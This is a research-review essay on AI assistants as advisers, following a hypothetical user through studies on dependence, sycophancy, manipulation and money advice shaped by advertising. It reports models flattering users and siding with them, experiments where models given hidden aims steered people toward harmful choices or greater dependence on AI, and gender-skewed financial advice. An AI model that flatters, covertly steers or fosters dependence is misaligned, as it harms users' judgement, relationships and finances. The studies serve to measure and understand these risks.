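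The researchers also tested overreliance by having the model suggest alternative uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the control group. The group with memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, which may not be a problem.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the study how comfortable they felt asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert for advice. Afterwards, participants were most comfortable asking the chatbot. The most important result for someone like Mara is that comfort with asking humans fell in the group with memory and the group without personalisation, but not in the group with survey profiles. The researchers suggest that a model using a survey profile seems more obviously like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for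 a friend.

The main published figures compare comfort with humans to comfort with the chatbot after the study, adjusted for each person's starting point, so they do not show how large the fall was. The survey group was clearly more comfortable than the control group about asking experts, but the difference for friends was less certain. Mara's habit of ringing her sister only after she has decided would fit the pattern, though nobody has shown that five days of ratings predict whom people call.

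Every participant used AI, so it is unclear whether the AI caused these changes. Thinking about boundaries and strained relationships for five days might make anyone warier of asking friends for help, even if they wrote in a notebook instead of using a chatbot. People might also rate anything as more useful once they are used to it. Comparison groups that kept a diary or talked to a human adviser would have helped to separate these explanations. The analysis also left out people who dropped out during the week, some of whom may have liked the model less.

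### Reliance and dependence

Reliance means using an adviser's output to form a belief or make a decision, whether or not that is wise. Dependence means the person can no longer easily reduce that reliance, or finds it hard to decide without it. Someone who follows all her accountant's recommendations relies on him heavily, but she isn't dependent if she could change accountants next year and manage well.

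People can also depend on advice without following it. Priya, who cancelled her plans when her assistant was offline, might ask it six times how to answer a friend's message, reject every suggestion and send the reply she had first written. Her weight of advice would be zero, but she would still be dependent if she could not send the reply without asking. To detect dependence, researchers need to see what happens when the adviser is unavailable or the person tries to use it less.

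Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can want something more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in people who talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month.

The researchers first needed to control how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, a "steering vector", which they could add to those numbers to make the model warmer and more personal, or subtract to make it cooler and more formal. They created five versions of the same model by multiplying the vector by values from −1 to +1. These versions kept their style when asked to change,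 whereas a user can often talk a model out of a style set by written instructions.

The main trial had 2,028 UK participants, who talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes a day. The researchers also randomly varied the subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

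At first, participants found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cool ones. They did not find the warm versions more helpful overall. Each week, participants in every group became sadder that their conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. People who used the warm versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The effects were strongest with moderate warmth, and the most intense version put people off.

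Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. This could be a sign of attachment, but people also feel sad at the end of a holiday they can easily live without. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model, although it took extra time. That was about twice the rate among people who had only one session.

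Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more over time while liking it less, and describe this as a signal of dependency. That is lower than the roughly 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since about 68% of participants wanted the model more and about 41% liked it less. The study's randomised comparison is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cooler one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

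Talking to the warmer versions for a month had no clear benefit for people's emotional or social health. At the end of the month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but they were no worse off than people who had a single session. The difference may be because the policy conversations did people some good.

The trial's measure of "reliance" mixes reliance with dependence. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they had used the model's information or acted on its advice that week, which is reliance in the ordinary sense. They also asked whether participants wished they could discuss problems or decisions with it between sessions, which is closer to dependence. They averaged the answers into one score, which was about nine points higher for people who discussed personal matters than for those who discussed policy,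 and the gap grew over the month. Neither question measured whether people could still decide without the model.

### Whether heavy use causes dependence

Heavy use of an assistant may make people dependent on it, or people who already find decisions difficult may use it more, and either could produce the same figures in a survey. The second explanation is plausible because Kämmer and colleagues report that anxious participants are more likely to seek advice from anyone. In a survey before the trial, Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from AI, but this could easily reflect what these people were like before they started using it. Similarly, experienced chatbot users in Luettgau and colleagues' trial followed advice more often. Experience may have taught them to trust chatbots, or they may have used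 chatbots more because they already trusted them.

The month-long trial shows that the product has at least some influence on the person. Participants did not choose how warm their model was or whether they discussed personal matters, and both affected how attached they became. But the researchers did not randomly vary how much people used the model; everyone in the main trial had roughly the same number of sessions. They compared a month of use with a single session, but did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

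The two explanations can also work together. Someone who worries about making the wrong choice asks the assistant and feels relieved, but gets less practice at deciding alone. The next decision then feels harder, and she has learned that asking relieves the worry. The findings on regret and shared responsibility make this loop plausible, but none of the three trials tested it.

If heavy use causes the difficulty, a cooler tone or occasional encouragement to decide before asking might prevent it. If the difficulty came first, limiting access could leave an anxious person with the same problem and nobody to ask. In either case, a company that can see someone consulting its assistant forty times a day has some reason to think they may be vulnerable.

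A more direct trial would recruit people who already use an assistant as their main adviser and randomly ask half of them to stop for a few weeks. Researchers could record which decisions they postponed, whom they asked instead and whether deciding became easier with time. If Mara rang her sister again and decided about the flat, she had probably been relying on the assistant without depending on it. Such a trial would probably underestimate how common dependence is, because the people least able to stop would be the least likely to volunteer.

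## Flattery, persuasion and manipulation in advice about relationships

How much someone relies on an adviser does not show whether the adviser influenced her fairly. Suppose that in week four, Mara asks whether to leave her partner, and the assistant replies: "He is clearly a narcissist. You deserve better." She reads it several times, feels relieved and starts looking at flats. The reply diagnoses a man who has never spoken to the assistant and then compliments Mara, though it contains no threat or obvious lie and might be right.

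### What kind of influence the reply has

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons she can weigh for herself. The reply gives no reasons for either of its two conclusions, so it does not qualify. It would come closer if the assistant named what he had done, explained why such behaviour tends to continue and said what would count against that view.

Flattery is praise or approval that goes beyond what the facts support. "You deserve better" seems to be flattery, because it would please almost anyone after a quarrel and it ranks Mara above a man who cannot give his side. Flattery can be harmless, as when a guest overpraises dinner, but it becomes a problem in advice when the pleasure of hearing it takes the place of a reason.

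A nudge, as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the word, is a deliberate, subtle influence that steers people towards better choices without coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. The reply to Mara similarly frames leaving as self-respect and staying as settling for less. Some defenders of nudges point out that advisers have to frame a choice somehow. *The Ethics of Manipulation* compares this to a crowded train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but a man is still not entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

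Coercion leaves a person without an acceptable alternative, usually because of a threat. The assistant would be coercing Mara if it threatened to show her messages to her partner unless she left the relationship. The reply contains nothing like this.

Manipulation is harder to define. The encyclopedia lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, exaggerating the case for one option and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's. Most definitions treat manipulation as trickery, as pressure or as a way of bypassing reason, but some philosophers think no single definition can cover it.

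### Hidden influence and trickery

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Mara can see every word of the reply and knows that it is advice, but she probably does not know that training on human ratings can make an assistant more likely to agree with her. Nothing is hidden if being aware of the influence means only knowing that she is being advised, but much is hidden if she must also understand why the assistant gave that advice.

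The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. People call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. One answer is that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. For example, a friend who wants a flatmate might openly urge Mara to leave her partner but conceal that motive.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that he himself accepts. A belief can fall short by being false, a desire by aiming at something the person has no reason to want, and an emotion by being out of proportion. Suppose a friend who wants a flatmate tells Mara that her partner is "clearly a narcissist". "Clearly" may make Mara more certain than her evidence allows, and "narcissist" may turn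 her hurt into contempt. If the friend doesn't believe what she is saying, she is manipulating Mara. If she sincerely believes it, she is careless at worst, because she is trying to move Mara towards what she thinks is true.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* accepts that Noggle's account covers many standard cases but argues that it "fails where it matters most". The account is awkward to apply to an AI assistant because it relies on the influencer's state of mind. The same two sentences count as manipulation from one speaker and not from another, and it is unclear what, if anything, the assistant believes about Mara's partner.

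### Manipulation without an intention

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also think manipulation requires intention, because the influence must be hidden on purpose. Nobody at the company chose the words Mara read. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can increase agreement with users simply because agreeable answers score higher. On both accounts, the reply is probably not manipulation unless someone wanted this effect. A company might have the required intention if it discovered the tendency and kept it because it was good for business, but not if it had tried to remove it and only partly succeeded.

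Some philosophers set a lower bar for manipulation. Michael Klenk, for example, has argued that it is careless influence, in which the influencer picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see her reasons. This describes training on ratings rather well, because an answer scores highly if raters like it, whether or not it helped them think. The drawback is that the definition would also cover most advertising and much of what friends say to each other after a break-up.

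Whether anyone intended the effect matters a great deal for blame but less for Mara. Bathroom scales that read two kilos light mislead their owner whether the shop tampered with them or they left the factory that way. Only the tampering is fraud, but the owner needs to know about the fault in either case, and a manufacturer that learns of it should fix it. Similarly, if training leads an assistant to make overconfident claims about absent partners, the company should fix that defect even if it has manipulated nobody.

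Calling the reply manipulative also would not settle whether Mara's decision to leave is her own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and his co-authors, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before claiming that manipulation reduces autonomy.

### Advice based on one side of the story

Relationship advice is especially prone to this kind of error. The assistant hears only the user's account, the partner cannot correct it, and nobody can directly observe whether the partner meant to hurt the user. The user can check an answer about a mortgage rate, but it is harder to check an explanation of why a partner went quiet at dinner, because even the partner may not know.

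In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe people who use a model to interpret other people's intentions. They note that models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to answer by filling in whatever the user left out. They also suggest that models may encourage rumination, because a model will discuss an unanswerable question for as long as the user likes.

Some invented numbers show how little a one-sided account can prove. Suppose that 2% of partners really fit the label "narcissist", and that 90% of people with such a partner would describe him as Mara did. Suppose also that 30% of people with an ordinary partner would write the same thing after a bad quarrel. The probability that her partner fits the label is then:

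(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6%

Her message has tripled the odds that her partner is a narcissist, but "clearly" is still unjustified. If she described five quarrels and each account were independent evidence, the probability would rise to about 83%. But the accounts are not independent, because she wrote them all, probably while upset. Once the assistant has supplied the word "narcissist", she may start to notice whatever fits it, and if her partner objects to the label, she may see his objection as a symptom too.

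An assistant makes the opposite mistake, which is just as serious, if Mara's partner frightens her and it keeps asking her to consider his point of view. This may teach her to distrust what she has seen. A one-sided account can still be accurate, and an adviser who demands the other side before taking fear seriously could put someone in danger. The assistant should be more cautious about judging his motives and character than about accepting Mara's account of what he did.

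### How often models take the user's side

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in March 2026. The paper tested 11 language models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. An LLM judge then recorded whether each answer explicitly endorsed the user's actions.

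According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did across general advice questions and Reddit posts, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general advice, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 47 points more, or about 86%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum had not. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

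The Reddit figure is less damning than it sounds because Cheng and colleagues included only posts where readers had condemned the writer, so the rate at which humans sided with the writer was zero by design. A model that chose at random would have sided with the writer about half the time. To distinguish flattery from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often models condemn writers whom the forum supported.

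The percentages for general advice and harmful actions also exclude answers that took no explicit position. For general advice, a typical model took a position in only 885 of the 3,027 cases. For harmful actions it did so in 1,432 of 6,560, so the 47% comes to very roughly one in ten of all answers. But an answer can imply approval without stating it. If Mara asks how to tell her partner she is leaving and the assistant helps, it has accepted that she should leave. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they also counted implicit approval.

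Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, criticise the use of Reddit for comparison because people there expect to argue. They instead compared live conversations in which participants talked to either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant about how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. The model affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%, so the gap remains in a fairer comparison. However, human advisers openly challenged the other person in only 3% of conversations, and the model never did. Strangers in a polite chat are evidently much gentler than Reddit users, so an assistant that fails to tell Mara she is wrong may be behaving like many of the people she could have asked.

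### Willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people in a quarrel. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them wrong, and read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the readers. In another, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

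On seven-point scales, people who read the supportive answer to the imagined dispute rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects. They may have arisen because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

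These differences do not show that flattery alone made people stubborn. In the imagined disputes, the alternative answer told people they were wrong, which may have made them more willing to apologise. Since everyone got one answer or the other, the comparison cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism.

For one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic model or a neutral one that took no side. After a single conversation, the sycophantic group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. So part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may come from the benefit of hearing criticism. For Mara, whether an answer is flattering or neutral may then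 matter less than whether anyone tells her what she might have got wrong.

### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial examined how repeated affirmation affects people's relationships. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Participants assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise.

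| Outcome, on seven-point scales | Sycophantic compared with neutral model |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |
| How much more understood people felt by humans than by the model | 0.13 compared with 0.56 points |
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the model | Smaller by 0.37 points |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
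| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |

Participants in the sycophantic group felt better understood by the model and found the people in their lives less satisfying by comparison, though they did not withdraw from their friends or feel less understood by them. The difference in satisfaction was only about a fifth of a point. It appeared even though the model kept no memory of earlier conversations, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year.

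A shorter experiment is closer to Mara's situation with her sister. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally turn to about a problem, then had them discuss the problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. Someone who feels she has already discussed her relationship enough has less reason to ring her sister before she decides.

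In a separate experiment, 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Users also tend to give higher ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential, so their approval is a poor safeguard.

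### Assistants with a hidden aim

An assistant that agrees too much has no hidden aim, but researchers have also tested assistants that were given one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents. One tried to help them, one had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and one had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics. Participants discussed hypothetical financial or emotional problems with the agent and rated four options before and after the conversation. In the emotional problems, the best option was to deal with the situation actively, and the harmful ones were disengaging, venting and self-blame.

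| Problem and agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional, helpful agent | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |
| Financial, helpful agent | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the helpful agent, but this does not affect the main result. The list of tactics barely increased how often people switched. Since a single instruction was enough to steer people, an operator would not need expertise in psychology.

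People resisted more in emotional matters than in financial ones, perhaps because they trust their intuition more about emotions. This is some evidence against the idea that people are easiest to mislead about relationships. However, the researchers had decided in advance which option was best, which is rarely possible in a real relationship. For example, venting to a friend about a partner may be what some people need.

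Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested hidden aims on a larger scale. 1,035 people in Britain and the US each chose an everyday question about relationships, health, work, money or privacy, and exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI, while others had a benevolent one or none. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

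When the model had a harmful aim, the odds that people would move towards the belief it served roughly doubled. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but that figure covers every version of the model and movement in either direction. Many people barely moved, and the median change was close to zero. Some of the statements are also reasonable to believe. A lonely person who became more convinced that "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" would count as having moved in the harmful direction, although the statement is true for some users.

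The definitions of manipulation can conflict when the steering is benevolent. If an assistant secretly steers a lonely user towards joining a choir, this is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, even if she ends up happier. On Noggle's account it may not be, provided that she has good reason to want to join. Mara would probably object less to this kind of steering, but she might still want to know about it.

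### Whether people notice

In a study by Sabour and colleagues, only 8% to 10% of people who discussed an assigned emotional problem with a manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody asked them directly. More than three quarters found these agents helpful. Ordinary flattery is probably even harder to notice. In a study reported by Stanford University, participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, perhaps partly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model answered that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

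People may even take agreement as a sign of honesty. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants who felt an adviser had agreed with them tended to rate that adviser, human or model, as less manipulative. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that a pleasing answer would be unlikely to make Mara suspicious.

Some evidence suggests that people reject bad advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) presented 663 people with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for an agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. A model recommended the selfish option with good reasons, bad reasons or no reasons. The bad reasons pushed people about seven points towards the generous choice. But these reasons were absurd, with one answer claiming that laptops might feel underappreciated and that aliens scan the internet for fair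 sales.

More importantly, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that users did not accept advice more readily when it came with reasons. In another of Landes and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted a model less after it had given them poor advice, yet its next recommendation influenced them just as much. People seem to check that advice is not ridiculous and then follow it, and a claim like "He is clearly a narcissist" would easily pass that check.

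This also makes rational persuasion harder to recognise, because a transcript full of sensible reasons does not show that those reasons changed Mara's mind. Shen and colleagues found that almost none of the scores from automatic tools that look for manipulative language predicted how far people's beliefs moved, so harmless wording is weak evidence that a conversation had little effect.

### From experiments to ordinary use

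The hidden-aim experiments show that people are susceptible to a model instructed to mislead them, but provide little evidence of how often ordinary assistants do this. The flattery experiments are closer to everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. But they measured only people's stated intentions right after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, and nobody followed up to see whether participants apologised.

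Real behaviour may change less. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants chose how much to donate, knowing that the researchers would carry out their decision if they won a lottery. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but chose to donate similar amounts whether they had talked to the model, a human adviser or nobody.

| Adviser | Average donation from £97 |
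| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The model apparently adapted its advice to what each person wanted, which may have left most decisions unchanged. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as for human advisers. But when the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

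That would be reassuring if Mara had already decided, after careful thought, to leave, but less so if she is angry on a Tuesday night and would feel differently by Friday. Agreement could then lead her to make plans based on a passing mood, even if it didn't change her answer that evening. Neither a donation made within minutes nor a single conversation about an old quarrel can capture this effect.

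Ordinary use differs from the experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Real users have months of history with an assistant and strong feelings about the outcome, but they also have partners who answer back, relatives who disagree, and time to change their minds. The size of the effect on actual apologies and break-ups is therefore unknown. There is much stronger evidence that assistants tend to side with the user than that this tendency ends relationships.

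### When support is what someone needs

An assistant may well help couples like the one in The New York Times who use ChatGPT as a mediator, because typing slows the argument down and the assistant's replies stay calm. If both partners describe the quarrel in the same conversation, the assistant also gets both accounts, which removes much of the problem of one-sided information. No trial seems to have compared such couples with others, so it is unclear how often this works or whether a short break would work as well.

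The benefit could disappear if each partner consulted an assistant alone. Mara and her partner might each describe the same argument, receive sympathy and come back more certain. Researchers could test this by giving a model each partner's account in a separate conversation and counting how often it tells both that they were right.

Newspaper columnists were also advising people after hearing only one side of a quarrel long before AI. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas with those of the New York Times column The Ethicist. The 187 raters, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the model's answers when they had to choose. But the raters were judging other people's problems and had no stake in being told they were right.

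The strongest defence of the reply to Mara is that people sometimes need validation. Someone whose partner has spent years telling her she is worthless may benefit more from "You deserve better" than from a balanced list of considerations, which could sound like doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people look to friends and family for this kind of emotional support, and that a sycophantic model provides more of it than a neutral one. In their three-week trial, the sycophantic model brought no wider benefits, such as feeling better understood by other people. But they had chosen situations in which approval was likely to be unwise, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are right to leave and afraid to trust themselves.

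The assistant can support Mara without judging her partner. It could say that being shouted at is frightening, that she does not have to accept it, and that she can leave without proving anything about his personality. These points depend on her own experience, which she knows better than anyone. The assistant could then ask whether she feels safe at home and what her sister thinks.

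## Money advice and the adviser's loyalty

An assistant could advise Mara calmly, without flattering or misleading her, and still serve someone else's interests. Suppose that when she asks in week six where to put her £40,000, it recommends a fund that tracks world stock markets and charges 0.6% a year. An almost identical fund charges 0.1%. Everything the assistant tells her about the fund is true, and she takes several days to decide. If markets return 5% a year before charges, after 20 years she will have about £9,500 less than she would have had in the cheaper fund.

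If the assistant suggested the more expensive fund because the fund's manager pays the assistant's provider a commission, the advice was accurate but disloyal. A loyal adviser chooses recommendations for the client's benefit. Mara could check every fact in the answer and still not discover that the assistant had chosen the fund for someone else's benefit.

### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person in a relationship of trust, such as a trustee, a solicitor or a company director. In English law, a fiduciary must not let his own interests, or his duties to someone else, conflict with his duty to the client. He also must not profit from his position. The client can authorise a conflict or a profit, but only if she knows the important facts.

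Courts apply these rules strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him give up the lease and the profits, although the child could not have had them otherwise. A court that allowed exceptions would have to work out how hard a trustee had tried for the beneficiary, and only the trustee knows that.

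A duty of care is different, because it requires reasonable skill, and a breach normally leads to compensation only if the client loses money. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Lord Justice Millett said that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" is not unfaithful. A skilled adviser who takes a secret commission is disloyal even if the client does well. Mara might lose a claim that the assistant's advice was careless, since a fund that tracks world markets is a reasonable choice. If the provider were her fiduciary, she could still claim the commission.

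Many people who give advice are not fiduciaries. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers and taken commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed no fiduciary duty, because they were pursuing their own commercial interests and had not undertaken to put the customers first. One of the three customers won anyway under a statute on unfair credit agreements, partly because the commission was so large.

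### How sound the advice is

The most detailed evidence on what assistants tell people to do with their money comes from Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an assistant. The first described their finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year and the third asked how to invest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, repeating these steps every year:

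1. They drew the messages of a respondent whose age, income and employment resembled the simulated person's, and replaced any figures in them with that person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Random events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in the market, determined where the person started the next year.

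In one example, a simulated 26-year-old with $62,223 after tax was paired with messages from someone who struggled to spend money and wanted to go out more. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, cheap index funds and a separate account for fun, which amounted to spending $44,378 and saving $17,845.

The advice mostly matched textbook recommendations. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly all owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. On average, they held about 65% of their wealth in shares, and this proportion fell after about age 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

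GPT-5.2 gave poor advice about job loss. When a simulated person became unemployed, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised cutting spending by a similar proportion, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economic model that the researchers used as a benchmark, spending barely falls because people use their savings to cover the gap. GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. Almost a third of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of assets. A more carefully written prompt with full financial details improved the advice on job loss and reduced the reliance on round numbers.

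The answers also differed by the writer's gender. People who followed the answers to women's messages had about $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60 than those who followed the answers to men's. They saved almost the same amount but held less of it in shares. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. About two thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings came from what men and women had written, and a third from the stated gender alone.

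Less wealth on average is not necessarily a worse result, since holding fewer shares also means less risk, which some of the women may have wanted. But a woman who had expressed no such wish would get more cautious advice just for mentioning her gender. This is a failure of care and fairness rather than loyalty, because nobody seems to profit from it.

The answers also named products that few people had asked about. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, a summary of the research, Vereckey adds that respondents rarely mentioned the two fund providers in the table.

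| Product | Share of respondents or prompts mentioning it | Share of answers mentioning it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-yield savings accounts | 3.5% | 59% |
| US government bonds and bills | 1% | 40% |
| Vanguard funds | Under 0.4% | 7% |
| iShares funds | Under 0.4% | 3.4% |

There is no sign that either company paid for these mentions. Both sell cheap index funds that people often discuss online, which probably explains why a language model names them. Still, the figures show how valuable a mention could be to an advertiser, since someone with no company in mind can ask where to put her savings and be given a company's name.

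### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated people followed the advice exactly every year of their lives, so the results show the effect of following it, not of receiving it. Real people might follow only the parts they like. Following the advice once would have raised share ownership among the respondents by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite a study of an AI investment adviser whose users acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took.

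The model answered each simulated question with no memory of earlier ones, and nobody argued with its answers. A real user who dislikes being told to save more can push back, and an assistant that tends to agree with users may give in. The respondents were also writing for a survey, not because they had just lost a job. The simulation left out housing, insurance and managing debt, so it would miss much of what matters to Mara, who may soon need a deposit and a month's rent.

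Evidence about real losses is much weaker. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey in which 19% of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, which commissioned the survey, sells access to human professionals. Investors can also lose $100 in a bad week even when the advice they followed was good.

### How the provider's interests can differ from the user's

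The simulation had no advertisers, but ChatGPT now does. OpenAI began testing ads in the US in February 2026, on the free version and the cheapest subscription. Its ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, and by October it was showing ads in 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*. The company has reason to want more ad revenue. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites internal documents projecting a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" two years earlier.

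OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers, that advertisers will not see conversations and that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. A separate system selects the ads, and OpenAI labels them as sponsored. When OpenAI began testing ads, it matched them to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads, according to its *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026). Users of the free version could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

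OpenAI at first kept ads in ChatGPT away from regulated topics. In April 2026 it stopped blocking them by default in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports. It opened its ad programme to more financial companies in May, and the trading app Robinhood has since advertised in ChatGPT, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. An OpenAI spokesperson gave budgeting tools as an example of what might be advertised after a broad question about money.

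OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026, updated 20 November) allow approved US advertisers to promote savings accounts, credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and investment services. OpenAI decides case by case. It does not accept ads for debt settlement or gold bullion, and outside the US it prohibits financial ads unless it has approved them.

The same policy keeps ads out of conversations that show serious financial hardship, relationship distress or "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". Mara's messages about her partner should carry no ads. But if she asked about her savings in a new chat, the question might look like an ordinary financial query, even though distress prompted it. OpenAI has to detect emotional dependence to apply this rule, which would make it harder for the company to argue in court that it could not have known which users were dependent.

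In September, OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can talk to an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that the conversation is labeled as an ad and kept separate from the user's earlier chat. The separation protects the original answer, but a user may move within a minute from an assistant that is supposed to help her to a similar one that works for a seller.

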